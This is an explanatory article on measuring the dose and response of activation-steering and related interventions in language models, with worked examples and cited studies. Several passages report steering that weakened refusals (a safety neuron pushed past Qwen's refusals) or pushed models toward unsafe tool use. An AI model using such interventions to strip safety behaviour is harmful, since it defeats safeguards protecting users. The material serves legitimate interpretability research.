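# Dose-response measurement for interventions on neural network internals

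## Internal interventions and the idea of a dose

Researchers usually study what one part of a neural network does by interfering with it. They run the model on some input, change a few of its internal numbers partway through, and compare the output with what the model produces without the change. This deliberate change is called an intervention. Interventions can help researchers locate the part responsible for a behaviour, or they can change the behaviour directly, for instance by making a language model refuse dangerous requests.

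The dose of an intervention is its size in some stated unit, and the response is the change it produces in the output or behaviour. Both terms come from pharmacology, where researchers routinely give the same substance at several doses and plot the response against the dose. In experiments on neural networks, researchers often choose a single strength, by convention or after a quick search, and report only the response at that strength.

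### What the model computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each block uses the vector to compute an update, then adds that update to the vector instead of overwriting it.

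The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. This additive structure makes intervention easy. A vector added at layer 10 becomes part of the same sum and remains available to every later layer unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

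The effect of a dose also depends on normalisation, which rescales the stream's vector to a standard size before each block reads it. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their algebra because it can be folded into the neighbouring weights, up to a varying scale factor, but that factor is the important part when choosing a dose. Liu (2026) points out in *Leverage Is Not Reach* that normalisation keeps the stream's direction and discards its length, so an added vector matters only in so far as it turns the stream. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to an activation (the stream's value at some point in the model) of length 10 turns the activation by 27 degrees. Adding the same vector to an activation of length 1,000 turns it by about 0.3 of a degree.

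### Four operations, each with a strength

The simplest operation is addition. The experimenter takes a direction v, a vector thought to represent some concept, and replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α is the coefficient. A direction used in this way is called a steering vector. A common way to obtain v is to run the model on two sets of prompts, such as safe and malicious requests about code, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses this method. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a typical set-up in which v has length 1 and αv is added at layer 40 at every token. The model always picks its most probable next token, so any difference between two runs must come from α. A run at α = 0 shows what the model does without the intervention.

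The method assumes that the model represents concepts as directions. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, find much better support for the claim that some concepts are represented this way than for the claim that all are.

Clamping fixes a feature at a chosen value. Features here come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic researchers used clamping in 2024 to steer its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Clamping is in effect an addition whose size varies by token. If the feature has value f on some token and the experimenter clamps it to c, the stream changes by (c − f) times the feature's direction. With c = 10, the multiplier is 10 on a token where the feature was inactive and 1 on a token where its value was already 9. Liu treats clamping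 a single neuron and adding to its output as the same operation for most architectures, since both move the stream along one line. The exceptions are Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which rescale the feed-forward output before adding it to the stream and so limit how far clamping any neuron can move the stream.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare it to lesion studies in neuroscience and list the usual replacements: zeros, the component's average over many inputs, its value on some other input, or its own value with random noise added. An experimenter can also remove a single direction from the stream, by subtracting the part of h that lies along v:

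h′ = h − (h·v / |v|²) v

Ablation has a strength even though its formula contains no coefficient. If a component usually outputs a value near 5 and outputs 6 on the prompt in question, replacing it with zero changes it by 6, while replacing it with its average changes it by 1. Removal can also be partial. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes suppressing a direction tied to overconfident answers at strengths from 0.1 to 1, across six combinations of model and dataset. In most of them, stated confidence matched accuracy best at an intermediate strength, and full suppression did the same or worse. An experiment that tried only complete removal would have underestimated how much suppressing the direction could improve that match.

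Activation patching copies a value from one run into another. The experimenter saves an activation while the model processes "The capital of Italy is" and inserts it while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the answer moves toward Rome, the patched location carried information about the country. (Geiger and colleagues note that some researchers also count ablations as patching.) The patch changes the stream by the difference between the two activations, so the choice of prompts sets the dose. Two prompts that differ in one word will usually give a smaller dose than two unrelated prompts. One advantage of patching over addition is that the model really produces the inserted value on some input, whereas a steering vector can push activations to values that no input would produce.

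All four operations are equivalent to adding some difference to h. That difference has a length, so the experimenter sets a dose even without choosing a number.

### The dose-response curve

In 1910 the physiologist Archibald Vivian Hill presented an equation for how haemoglobin takes up oxygen, a history that Aronson (2019), in *When I Use a Word . . . A V Hill and concentration-effect curves*, recounts. Pharmacologists now fit a four-parameter version of it to drug effects of many kinds:

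E(d) = E0 + (Emax − E0) / (1 + (EC50/d)^h)

Here d is the dose and E(d) is the level of the measured behaviour at that dose. E0 is the baseline, the level with no intervention, and Emax is the plateau that the curve approaches as the dose grows. EC50 is the midpoint dose, at which the behaviour is halfway between baseline and plateau. The exponent h is a single number that sets the steepness of the curve, and is unrelated to the activation h above.

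In an invented example, a direction makes a model refuse requests. Without it, the model refuses 10% of a set of test prompts. The plateau is 90%, the midpoint dose (EC50) is 4 and the steepness is 2. At dose 2, EC50/d is 2 and its square is 4, so the formula gives a refusal rate of 10 + 80/(1 + 4) = 26%. The table shows this curve beside three others, each with one parameter changed.

| Dose | Original curve | Steepness 4 | Midpoint dose 8 | Plateau 50% |
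|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 26% | 30% |
| 8 | 74% | 85% | 50% | 42% |
| 16 | 85% | 90% | 74% | 48% |

Raising the steepness keeps the midpoint the same but confines the rise to a narrower range of doses. The dose that produces 90% of the full rise is always 81^(1/h) times the dose that produces 10% of it, which is a factor of 81 at steepness 1, 9 at steepness 2 and 3 at steepness 4. A steep rise is easy to miss if the tested doses are far apart. Doubling the midpoint dose moves every value one row down the table, so the direction needs twice the dose to produce the same effect. Lowering the plateau shrinks the rise at every dose. The midpoint stays at 4, but the refusal rate there is now 30%, because the midpoint is always halfway up the curve's own range and does not correspond to a fixed level of behaviour.

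Pharmacologists have separate words for those last two properties. Potency describes how little of a substance is needed, so a lower midpoint dose means higher potency. Efficacy describes how large the effect can become at any dose. *Algebraic study of receptor-ligand systems* (Sta, Adamer and Molina-Paris, 2022) measures efficacy as the difference between the highest and lowest response, Emax − E0 in the formula.

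People often confuse potency with efficacy. In *An unbiased metric of antiproliferative drug effect in vitro*, Harris, Frick and colleagues (2016) treated breast cancer cells with two metabolic inhibitors. Rotenone reached its half-maximal effect at about 8.5 nanomolar and phenformin at about 25 micromolar, which makes rotenone roughly 3,000 times as potent. Yet at saturating doses, cells treated with rotenone kept multiplying slowly, while phenformin made the population shrink, so phenformin had the greater efficacy. The choice of response can mislead as badly as the choice of dose. The standard measurement, a count of living cells at a fixed time, showed the difference in potency but not the difference in efficacy, which Harris and colleagues saw only when they measured growth rates.

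The invented directions in the table behave the same way. At dose 4, the direction with the 50% plateau looks slightly better than the one with the midpoint at 8 (30% against 26%), but at dose 16 it looks much worse (48% against 74%). A reader could not tell from a measurement at any single dose which of the two is less potent and which has less efficacy.

### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories test the original direction from the table on the same model. Laboratory A adds it at dose 1 and tries 50 prompts. The model refuses 5 of them without the direction and 7 with it. That difference is well within chance, so the laboratory reports no effect. Laboratory B adds the direction at dose 60. The model repeats one word until it reaches its output limit, and the laboratory reports that the direction damages the model and is not specific to refusal.

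Both measurements are correct, and a dose of 8 would have brought refusals to 74%, assuming the text was still coherent at that dose. The two measurements alone could wrongly suggest that the results conflict or that the direction is useless. The formula predicts a refusal rate near 90% at dose 60, rather than the collapse Laboratory B saw, because it describes the target behaviour and has no term for collapse.

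Liu reports that interventions of a fixed size give contradictory results for the same neuron, which appears controllable or merely destructive depending on a dose chosen by convention. When the dose was scaled to the model, some neurons that had looked destructive appeared controllable. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) also reports dose sweeps that passed through a point where behaviour flipped, a workable middle region and a point of collapse.

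A single-dose result can mislead even when it looks sensible, and this is harder to notice than collapse. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered models in ordinary chat and again inside a tool-using agent, then divided the effect in the agent by the effect in chat. A ratio near 1 suggests that nothing changed. Llama-3.1-8B gave 1.00 at dose 9, and Qwen2.5-7B gave 1.04 at dose 53. But the full curves had shifted. In the agent, Llama's midpoint dose rose from 4.8 to 5.9, while Qwen's fell from 33.0 to 20.6. Both ratios came from doses well above the midpoints, probably so near the plateau that a sideways shift of the curve barely changed the effect. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio was above 1 at some dose and below 1 at another.

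The rise on Llama is the less certain of the two shifts, because its confidence interval reaches zero under a stricter rule for discarding high doses. The other four cases support the point about the ratio without the Llama result.

The curve has four unknowns, so four doses are only enough to determine it, and testing whether it is wrong takes at least five. Pinto required at least five doses that spanned at least a factor of four and lay on both sides of the midpoint. In the raw data from an earlier study of the same question, only one of 25 dose grids met that standard.

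### Where the comparison with drugs is loose

Unlike a drug dose, a steering coefficient can be negative, and −α pushes the model away from the concept. The nearest thing in pharmacology is an inverse agonist, which the Pharmacology Education Project defines as a substance that binds to the same site as an activating drug and produces the opposite effect. An inverse agonist is a different molecule from the activating drug, whereas an experimenter reverses a steering vector by changing a sign. Each sign needs its own curve, with d as the size of the push, because the two curves may not be mirror images. Liu found that on the sign that does not control the behaviour, the output can collapse without the behaviour ever having changed.

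A transformer also has no receptor for the vector to bind to. *A single unified model for fitting simple to complex receptor response data* notes that Hill's equation began as an empirical description, so it can be fitted to a steered model's responses without assuming a binding mechanism. A good fit is therefore not evidence that anything drug-like is happening inside the model. The curve also won't always fit, because some responses are bell-shaped, rising and then falling as the dose increases. Pharmacologists see such responses, and the overconfidence experiments above produced something similar.

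The biggest practical problem with the idea of a dose is the units. A nanomolar concentration means the same thing in every laboratory, but the effect of a coefficient of 20 depends on the lengths of the vector it multiplies and the activation to which that vector is added. In *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a search found that the best coefficient was 1 for one way of constructing the direction and 20 for three others, on most of the same models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes coefficients of up to 5,000 for a Gemma model and up to 500 for a Qwen model, whose activations are shorter. Pinto's midpoint doses in chat range from 4.8 for Llama-3.1-8B to 2,320 for Gemma-3-12B, but this does not make the Llama direction 480 times as potent in any useful sense. Comparing potencies across models requires a common scale for doses. The obvious candidate is the relative dose, which is the length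 of the added vector divided by the length of the activation.

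## Units for the strength of an intervention

Activations in a model differ in length, so dividing by activation length requires choosing which length to use. Researchers also measure doses against the usual spread of activations, a feature's highest value, the angle of the resulting activation or the change in the output. Each unit is in effect a rule for choosing the coefficient α. In the table, v has length 1, r is the length of the activation h, and c is the cosine of the angle between h and v before the intervention.

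| Unit | Coefficient that delivers it | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | α | Length of the added vector |
| Relative dose g | g·r | Added length as a share of the activation's length |
| Natural standard deviations a | a·s, where s is the standard deviation of h·v on ordinary inputs | Size of the push compared with normal variation along v |
| Feature maximum m | m·f_max − f, where f is the feature's current value and f_max its highest on some corpus | Final value of the feature |
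| Target cosine γ | r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c) | Final angle between activation and v |
| KL cap K | The largest α that keeps the average KL divergence within K, found by search | Disturbance to the model's predictions |

The raw coefficient is the number in the code, and anyone with the same model, layer and vector can reuse it exactly. It means little elsewhere, partly because not everyone scales v to length 1. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a learned vector to reasoning models to make them handle dangerous requests more safely, using a coefficient of 1 on a model with 8 billion parameters, 8 on one with 1.5 billion and 12 on one with 7 billion. Despite its low coefficient, the 8B model did not receive an especially weak push. For the two smaller models, the researchers capped the added length at 0.55 of the average activation length to match the push on the 8B model.

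### Whose length?

To state a relative dose, the experimenter must choose which tokens supply the length r. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, set α to a multiple of the median length at the chosen layer when steering five models toward saying they could not answer a question. Zhang and colleagues used the mean length at the token they edited. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, used the root mean square over all the tokens of a prompt to study how a person's past conduct affects a model's moral choices. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, made the coefficient a multiple of each steered token's own length.

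The three averages nearly agree when lengths are similar. Lim and colleagues found that the mean and median differed by about 1%, but they measured only the last token of each prompt. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured lengths at more token positions, three-quarters of the way through the layers of seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation was 7% of the mean across last prompt tokens and 11% across generated tokens, but 479% across all prompt tokens. The first few tokens inflate that last figure, because in Llama and Qwen models the first token's activation vector can be far longer than the rest.

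Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and the activation vector has length 4,000 at the first token and 80 at each of the other 99. The median length is 80, the mean is 119 and the root mean square is 408. A relative dose of 0.1 means adding a vector of length 8, 12 or 41, depending on which average is used. A vector of length 41 is about half the length of the activation at each of the 99 ordinary tokens, so the dose there is about five times the stated one. Doses that La Cava and Tagarelli state as 10% could understate the dose on most tokens in the same way, though how much depends on the model and layer.

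A fixed α gives tokens uneven doses even when it is based on a sensible average length. In Gemma-2-9B, Aparin and Gaintseva found that the standard deviation of activation length was 53% of the mean even among last prompt tokens. A coefficient that gives g = 0.5 at the mean length gives 1.06 for an activation one standard deviation shorter and 0.33 for one that is one standard deviation longer. Setting the dose per token removes this variation, but the added vector then grows with the activation. In the invented prompt, the opening token would receive a vector of length 400 and the others a vector of length 8.

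### From relative dose to rotation

The relative dose has a geometric meaning, which is easiest to see when h and v are at right angles. Adding a vector of length gr along v gives an activation with a component of gr along v and a component of r at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the new length is r√(1 + g²). The cosine of the angle θ between the steered activation and v is the component along v divided by the new length:

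cos θ = gr / (r√(1 + g²)) = g/√(1 + g²)

The length r cancels, so the same g produces the same rotation in two models with very different activation lengths. If the coefficient is held fixed instead, the rotation can differ. A unit vector with coefficient 40 gives g = 0.5 and a cosine of 0.45 where activations have length 80, but g = 0.2 and a cosine of 0.20 where they have length 200. Matching the first result at length 200 would require a coefficient of 100.

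| Relative dose g | Cosine with v | Turn away from the original activation | New length ÷ old length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 6° | 1.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 11° | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 27° | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 63° | 2.24 |

The cosine is almost equal to g at small doses but flattens at large ones. Going from g = 1 to g = 2 turns the activation by only another 18 degrees, so the angle is a poor scale for distinguishing very strong additions.

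Right angles are a fair default, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But a steering direction is not random with respect to the activations it came from. Pinto measured a starting cosine of −0.328 in Llama-3.1-8B during ordinary chat and −0.175 inside a tool-using agent. When the starting cosine is c, the same triangle gives

cos θ = (c + g)/√(1 + 2cg + g²)

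Solving this for g gives the target-cosine rule in the first table, which Aparin and Gaintseva derive. Reaching a cosine of 0.45 takes g = 0.50 from a right angle, 0.67 from the agent's starting point and 0.80 from the chat starting point. The same relative dose can therefore leave two activations at noticeably different angles to the direction.

### Does length matter once the angle is fixed?

Transformer blocks normalise their inputs, so one might expect only an activation's angle to matter. Some steering methods are based on this idea and rotate the activation without changing its length. Aparin and Gaintseva describe two of them. Angular Steering (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations within a plane, and Spherical Steering (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) moves them along the shortest arc toward the target direction. Both rely on the claims that an activation's direction encodes concepts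 and that keeping its length protects the quality of the text.

Aparin and Gaintseva found good evidence that concepts are encoded in an activation's direction rather than its length. They trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. On one sentiment dataset, a classifier for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 92.5% of the time with the full activation, 92.4% with the activation scaled to length 1, and 53.4% with the length alone, which is close to guessing. The other models and datasets showed the same pattern.

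The claim about text quality was less well supported. The researchers steered models to the same cosine in two ways. One let the activation's length grow, as ordinary addition does, and the other restored the original length. At low target cosines, the two methods gave similar results. At high targets, restoring the length caused a much larger rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and a larger loss of accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers also held the cosine at 0.7 and lengthened the rotated activation by 20%. Perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the target behaviours changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

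An activation's length can still matter when each block normalises its input. The next block computes the same update whatever the length, but adds it to the unnormalised stream, where it turns a short vector more than a long one. Rotating an activation towards v at constant length also shrinks the part perpendicular to v. If the activation starts at right angles to v, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 leaves that part at 71% of its original size. Stretching the result by 20% brings it back to 86%, and plain addition leaves it at 100%. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strong rotation leaves too little room for the other information a model needs to write coherently. The percentages fit that explanation, but the experiments did not test it directly.

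The effect of length may depend on how the rotation is spread across tokens. When they used a single coefficient for all tokens and then restored each token's length, the results barely differed from plain addition, but length made a large difference when they forced every token to the same high cosine. They also steered at only one layer per model. The largest stretch they tried was 20%, so the best length at a cosine of 0.7 could be greater than that.

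Xenos and colleagues also tested Angular Steering, in a comparison of methods for making models express emotions. On a 100-point scale, Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.5 without steering, 18.1 with Angular Steering and 58.6 with ordinary addition of a difference of averages. These scores are evidence against Angular Steering as they ran it, but weaker evidence about length, because the two methods also turn the activation differently.

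On this evidence, the angle largely determines the effect on the target behaviour, and the length affects how well the model keeps working. The distinction hardly matters for weak additions. If an activation starts perpendicular to the added vector, bringing it to a cosine of 0.3 with that vector lengthens it by only 5%. Bringing it to a cosine of 0.7 lengthens it by 40%, so the angle alone does not fully specify the dose.

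### Units based on normal variation

A relative dose compares the size of the intervention with the whole activation, most of which is unrelated to v. Experimenters can instead compare it with how much activations normally vary along v. They run the model on ordinary text, compute the projection h·v at each token, and take the standard deviation s of those values. A dose of two standard deviations then adds 2s along v. Ordinary inputs produce shifts of this size fairly often.

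A dose that is moderate relative to the activation's length can still push the model far outside its natural range along v. If an activation of length 80 were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its projection onto a typical direction would have a size of about 80/√4096 = 1.25. A coefficient of 40, or g = 0.5, would be 32 times that. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, but even with s = 5, the same coefficient is eight standard deviations.

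This unit depends heavily on the text used to measure s. Activations will vary little along a direction for legal language if the text is a corpus of recipes, so two standard deviations will be a tiny change. The unit also complicates control experiments, because the same dose in standard deviations usually requires adding vectors of different lengths for two different directions.

For a sparse autoencoder feature, the highest value on a corpus offers a similar reference point. Clamping to m = 1 sets the feature to that maximum, and m = 5 sets it to five times the maximum. Because the maximum comes from a single token and can only rise as the corpus grows, a high percentile would be steadier. The unit also doesn't account for activation length. If activations have length 80 and the feature's direction has length 1, clamping an inactive feature to its maximum gives g = 0.075 when the maximum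 is 6 and g = 0.75 when it is 60.

### A cap on the change in the output

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p gives the model's next-token probabilities without the intervention and q gives them with it, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. The experimenter fixes a limit K and increases α until the average divergence over some reference prompts reaches it. The limit means the same thing for any architecture, and it needs no assumption about activation lengths.

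However, equal divergences need not mean equal changes in behaviour. If a model chooses between "yes" and "no", moving "yes" from 90% to 50% gives a divergence of 0.37 (using natural logarithms), while moving it from 50% to 90% gives 0.51. The divergence also depends on the reference prompts. A direction that affects only dangerous requests will barely change the output on everyday questions, so a cap on divergence measured on everyday questions permits a very large coefficient.

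A more basic objection to using divergence as a dose is that it is already a response. A plot of refusal rate against divergence shows how much refusal changes for a given total disturbance to the output. This helps in judging how targeted an intervention is, but it cannot show how little of the intervention was needed. Divergence works better as a limit on a dose stated in another unit. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this for their two smaller models, keeping the relative dose at or below 0.55 and rejecting any coefficient that raised the model's average loss on safe continuations by more than 2.5%.

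### Which tokens, and for how long

A relative dose of 0.5 on one token is a very different treatment from the same dose on every token. Lim and colleagues added their vector at every token, La Cava and Tagarelli at every token of the prompt, and Xenos and colleagues at each token during generation. When the experimenter doses every generated token, the total amount also depends on the length of the reply, so a reply of 400 tokens receives twice as many additions as a reply of 200.

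Many of those additions may be unnecessary. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only a short run of tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, short runs, and sometimes a single token, often kept much of the effect of continuous steering while doing less damage to general abilities. Brief steering could even affect the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

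An early intervention can affect later text because attention carries the altered activation to later tokens. It may also change the next word, which then becomes part of the context. Zhu and Zhu proved that, under certain conditions, altering one existing token can make an attention head produce the exact output that an extra prompt token would have produced. Their proof holds the surrounding activations fixed and covers one layer at a time, so it does not show that altering a token is equivalent to adding one across a whole model.

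Zhang and colleagues measured the two routes separately and found that nearly all of the effect in their experiment came from one changed token of text. They edited the 8B model's activations once, at the third token of its written reasoning, and the share of fully safe outputs on 273 harmful prompts rose from 29% to 82%. When they left the activations alone and substituted only the next token that the edit would have produced, they got about 98% of that safety gain. Making the edit but forcing the original next token gave almost none of it.

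Timing matters as well as duration. With the same vector at the same length, edits at the second to sixth tokens of the reasoning improved safety much more than edits at the seventh to ninth. When the researchers put neutral words at the start of the reasoning, the most effective position moved to the fourth token after those words. An experimenter therefore can't calculate a total dose by multiplying the dose by the number of tokens. Zhu and Zhu found conditions under which a strong push on one token approximates weaker pushes on several, but only for the outputs of attention.

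### Does normalising make models comparable?

Pinto tested this on the midpoint doses from chat, which varied 479-fold across six combinations of model and steering task, drawn from five models. Pinto divided each midpoint by the model's average activation length in chat and had registered in advance that a remaining spread below 10-fold would count as success. The spread fell to 21.7-fold, so the test failed.

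The failure came from one model, Gemma-3-12B. Without it, the normalised midpoints differed by a factor of only 2.68. However, the raw midpoints of those five combinations differed by a factor of only 6.8, which would have met the target without normalisation, so only Gemma really tested whether normalisation helped enough. Since doses multiply, a logarithmic scale is the fairer way to judge the improvement. On that scale, reducing the factor from 479 to 21.7 removes about half of the spread.

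Lim and colleagues found the same exception. Median activation lengths at their chosen layers ranged from 8 in Llama 3.1 to 60,779 in Gemma 3. For each model, they chose the smallest dose that achieved at least 95% of the best result, among doses that left no more than 10% of outputs invalid. The chosen coefficients ranged from 5.2 to 3,039, a factor of 583. As relative doses, four of the five were between 0.5 and 0.65, but Gemma 3's was 0.05. They had to search a separate grid for Gemma 3, from 0.01 to 0.1, instead of the grid from 0.2 to 1.1 that they used for the other models.

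They link the small dose to Gemma 3's long activations. Length alone can't explain it, because the relative dose is already divided by length. Something else about the model must make it respond, or lose coherence, after a smaller change in direction. Uneven length doesn't explain it either, because Aparin and Gaintseva found highly uneven lengths in Gemma 2, which Lim and colleagues steered at an ordinary relative dose of 0.65.

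Normalised doses can also vary because some models are more sensitive to a direction than others, just as two people can respond differently to the same dose per kilogram. Pinto's test cannot distinguish such differences from a flaw in the unit. The same uncertainty arises in *PRISM*, where Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) steered models toward unsafe tool use with doses already scaled to each model's activations. The doses they selected still ranged from 1 in Ministral-3-8B to 8 in Qwen3.5-9B. Their selection rule limited the loss of accuracy on legitimate tasks, so the selected doses depend on how much steering each model tolerated as well as how much it needed.

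The scale used to measure the response can also create apparent differences between models. At the same nominal 10% dose, La Cava and Tagarelli raised the probability of the moral choice by 17.1 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B but only 0.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B, even though the odds of the moral choice in Qwen rose twelvefold. Qwen's probabilities were presumably already close to 0 or 100%, which leaves little room for change in percentage points.

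Some researchers normalise the response instead of the dose. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) divides each effect by the spread that random directions produce in the same model on the same measure. This corrects for models that shift easily under any intervention. It worked reasonably well for some measures of risk-taking, although on one of them the ratio was still 23 for a Qwen model and 12 for a Ministral model. On another measure, the ratio ranged from 8 to 47, and a model's sensitivity to random directions was almost unrelated to its sensitivity to the directions under test, so there was little reason to divide one by the other.

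## Why the response is not proportional to the dose

The response is not proportional to the dose in any unit. A probability can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so equal increases in dose change it less and less as it nears either limit. Competition between words bends the dose-response curve further, and at very large doses normalisation makes the output independent of the prompt.

### From log-odds to an S-shaped curve

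The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and unlike probabilities, log-odds have no upper or lower limit. They are convenient here because a language model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", the log-odds of "yes" are therefore the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit.

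Suppose an experimenter adds αv to the activation h after the last layer, in a model without normalisation. The final matrix holds one vector for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the activation. If u is the "yes" vector minus the "no" vector, the log-odds of "yes" are

(h + αv)·u = b + aα

where b = h·u is the baseline and a = v·u is the slope. The log-odds rise in a straight line, and converting them back to a probability gives an S-shaped curve:

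p(α) = 1/(1 + e^−(b + aα))

The table shows this curve for baseline log-odds of −3 and a slope of 1.

| Dose | Log-odds | Probability | Gain over the previous dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

Each unit of dose adds 1 to the log-odds, but going from dose 1 to dose 2 raises the probability by 15 percentage points, while going from dose 5 to dose 6 raises it by only 7. The probability p rises at a rate of a·p(1 − p) per unit of dose, where a is the log-odds added per unit, and this rate is largest when p is 50%. The measured effect of a dose therefore depends heavily on the prompt's starting probability.

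The midpoint dose also depends on the prompt, because the log-odds reach 0 at a dose of −b/a. Suppose half of a test set has baseline log-odds of −1 and the other half −5. The average probability still reaches 50% at dose 3, but it is 26% at dose 1 and 74% at dose 5, compared with 12% and 88% in the table. Averaging over varied prompts therefore produces a shallower curve than any single prompt has. Always picking the most probable token makes the curve steeper, because the answer to the prompt in the table would be "no" at every dose below 3 and "yes" at every dose above it.

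This curve resembles the Hill equation but differs in a way that matters when fitting curves. Each added unit of dose raises the log-odds of the response (as a share of the full rise) by the same amount, whereas in the Hill equation each doubling of the dose does.

### Does the straight line hold in real models?

The derivation is exact only when the vector is added after the last layer. If it is added earlier, the later blocks can make the log-odds a nonlinear function of the dose. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a concept's log-odds are a linear function of the activation and that the directions for different concepts barely overlap. Adding α times a concept's direction then adds aα to its log-odds, for some constant a. The S-shape follows mathematically from these assumptions, so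 the support for it has to come from the experiments.

They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, some of them typical of a psychopathic or narcissistic person. They varied the coefficient and also the number N of examples in the prompt, from 0 to 128, that answered such questions in character. Their formula for the log-odds of an in-character answer has four fitted numbers, a, b, γ and k:

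log-odds = b + aα + γN^k

One interpretation is that steering changes the model's prior belief in the persona, and the examples are evidence for it. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for doses left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Correlations were similar for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

These results are good evidence that steering and examples add up on the log-odds scale, but weaker evidence for an exactly straight line, since many S-shaped curves would correlate strongly with probabilities that run from near 0 to near 100%. The formula also describes averages over many prompts. The main analysis included only doses at which the probability kept changing in one direction (coefficients between −3 and 3 for three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two). Steering usually worked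 in only one layer or a few, and it had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct.

If the effects of dose and examples add, more of one can make up for less of the other. With a slope of 1 and a baseline of −3, examples that add 2 to the log-odds lower the midpoint dose from 3 to 1. The midpoint dose therefore depends on both the direction and the prompt, and changing the prompt can make the same direction look three times as potent.

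For some single neurons, the response is clearly not a straight line. Liu tested a safety-related neuron in Qwen2.5-3B on 24 prompts. Doses of up to 10 in either direction never got past the model's refusals, but a dose of +50 did on 13 prompts and −50 did on 4. Both signs therefore weakened refusal, whereas on a straight line opposite signs would have opposite effects. Liu's explanation is that the margin protecting the refusal shrinks with the square of the dose. The lack of successes at small doses would not by itself rule out a straight line, as the example of the most probable token shows.

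### Competition between tokens

A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and raising one token's probability lowers others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the consequences in a simplified model without attention or normalisation. It gives each context its own freely adjustable vector and multiplies that vector by a single matrix to get the logits. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has the same probability after every context of its own concept, and a lower fixed probability after every other context. The researchers also assume the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a fixed list of words.

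In this model, adding α times a difference of averages multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on the token, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′))

M(z) is the average log-probability of token z in the contexts that show the target concept, minus its average log-probability in the contrasting contexts. The following example uses an invented vocabulary of four tokens and steers toward joy.

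| Token | M | Dose 0 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 2 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 29% | 62% | 84% |
| happy | 1 | 9% | 15% | 24% | 36% | 28% | 14% |
| fine | 0 | 60% | 63% | 58% | 32% | 9% | 2% |
| sad | −1 | 30% | 19% | 11% | 2% | <1% | <1% |
| *joyful + happy* | | 10% | 18% | 31% | 65% | 90% | 98% |

The probability of "happy" peaks near dose 2 and then falls, even though "happy" is a joyful word. As the dose increases, a token's probability rises only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average starts at −0.19 and climbs toward 2 as probability moves to the tokens with high M. "Fine" peaks just before dose 0.5, when the average passes its M of 0, and "happy" peaks at about dose 2.1, when the average passes its M of 1. "Joyful" has the highest M, so its probability never falls.

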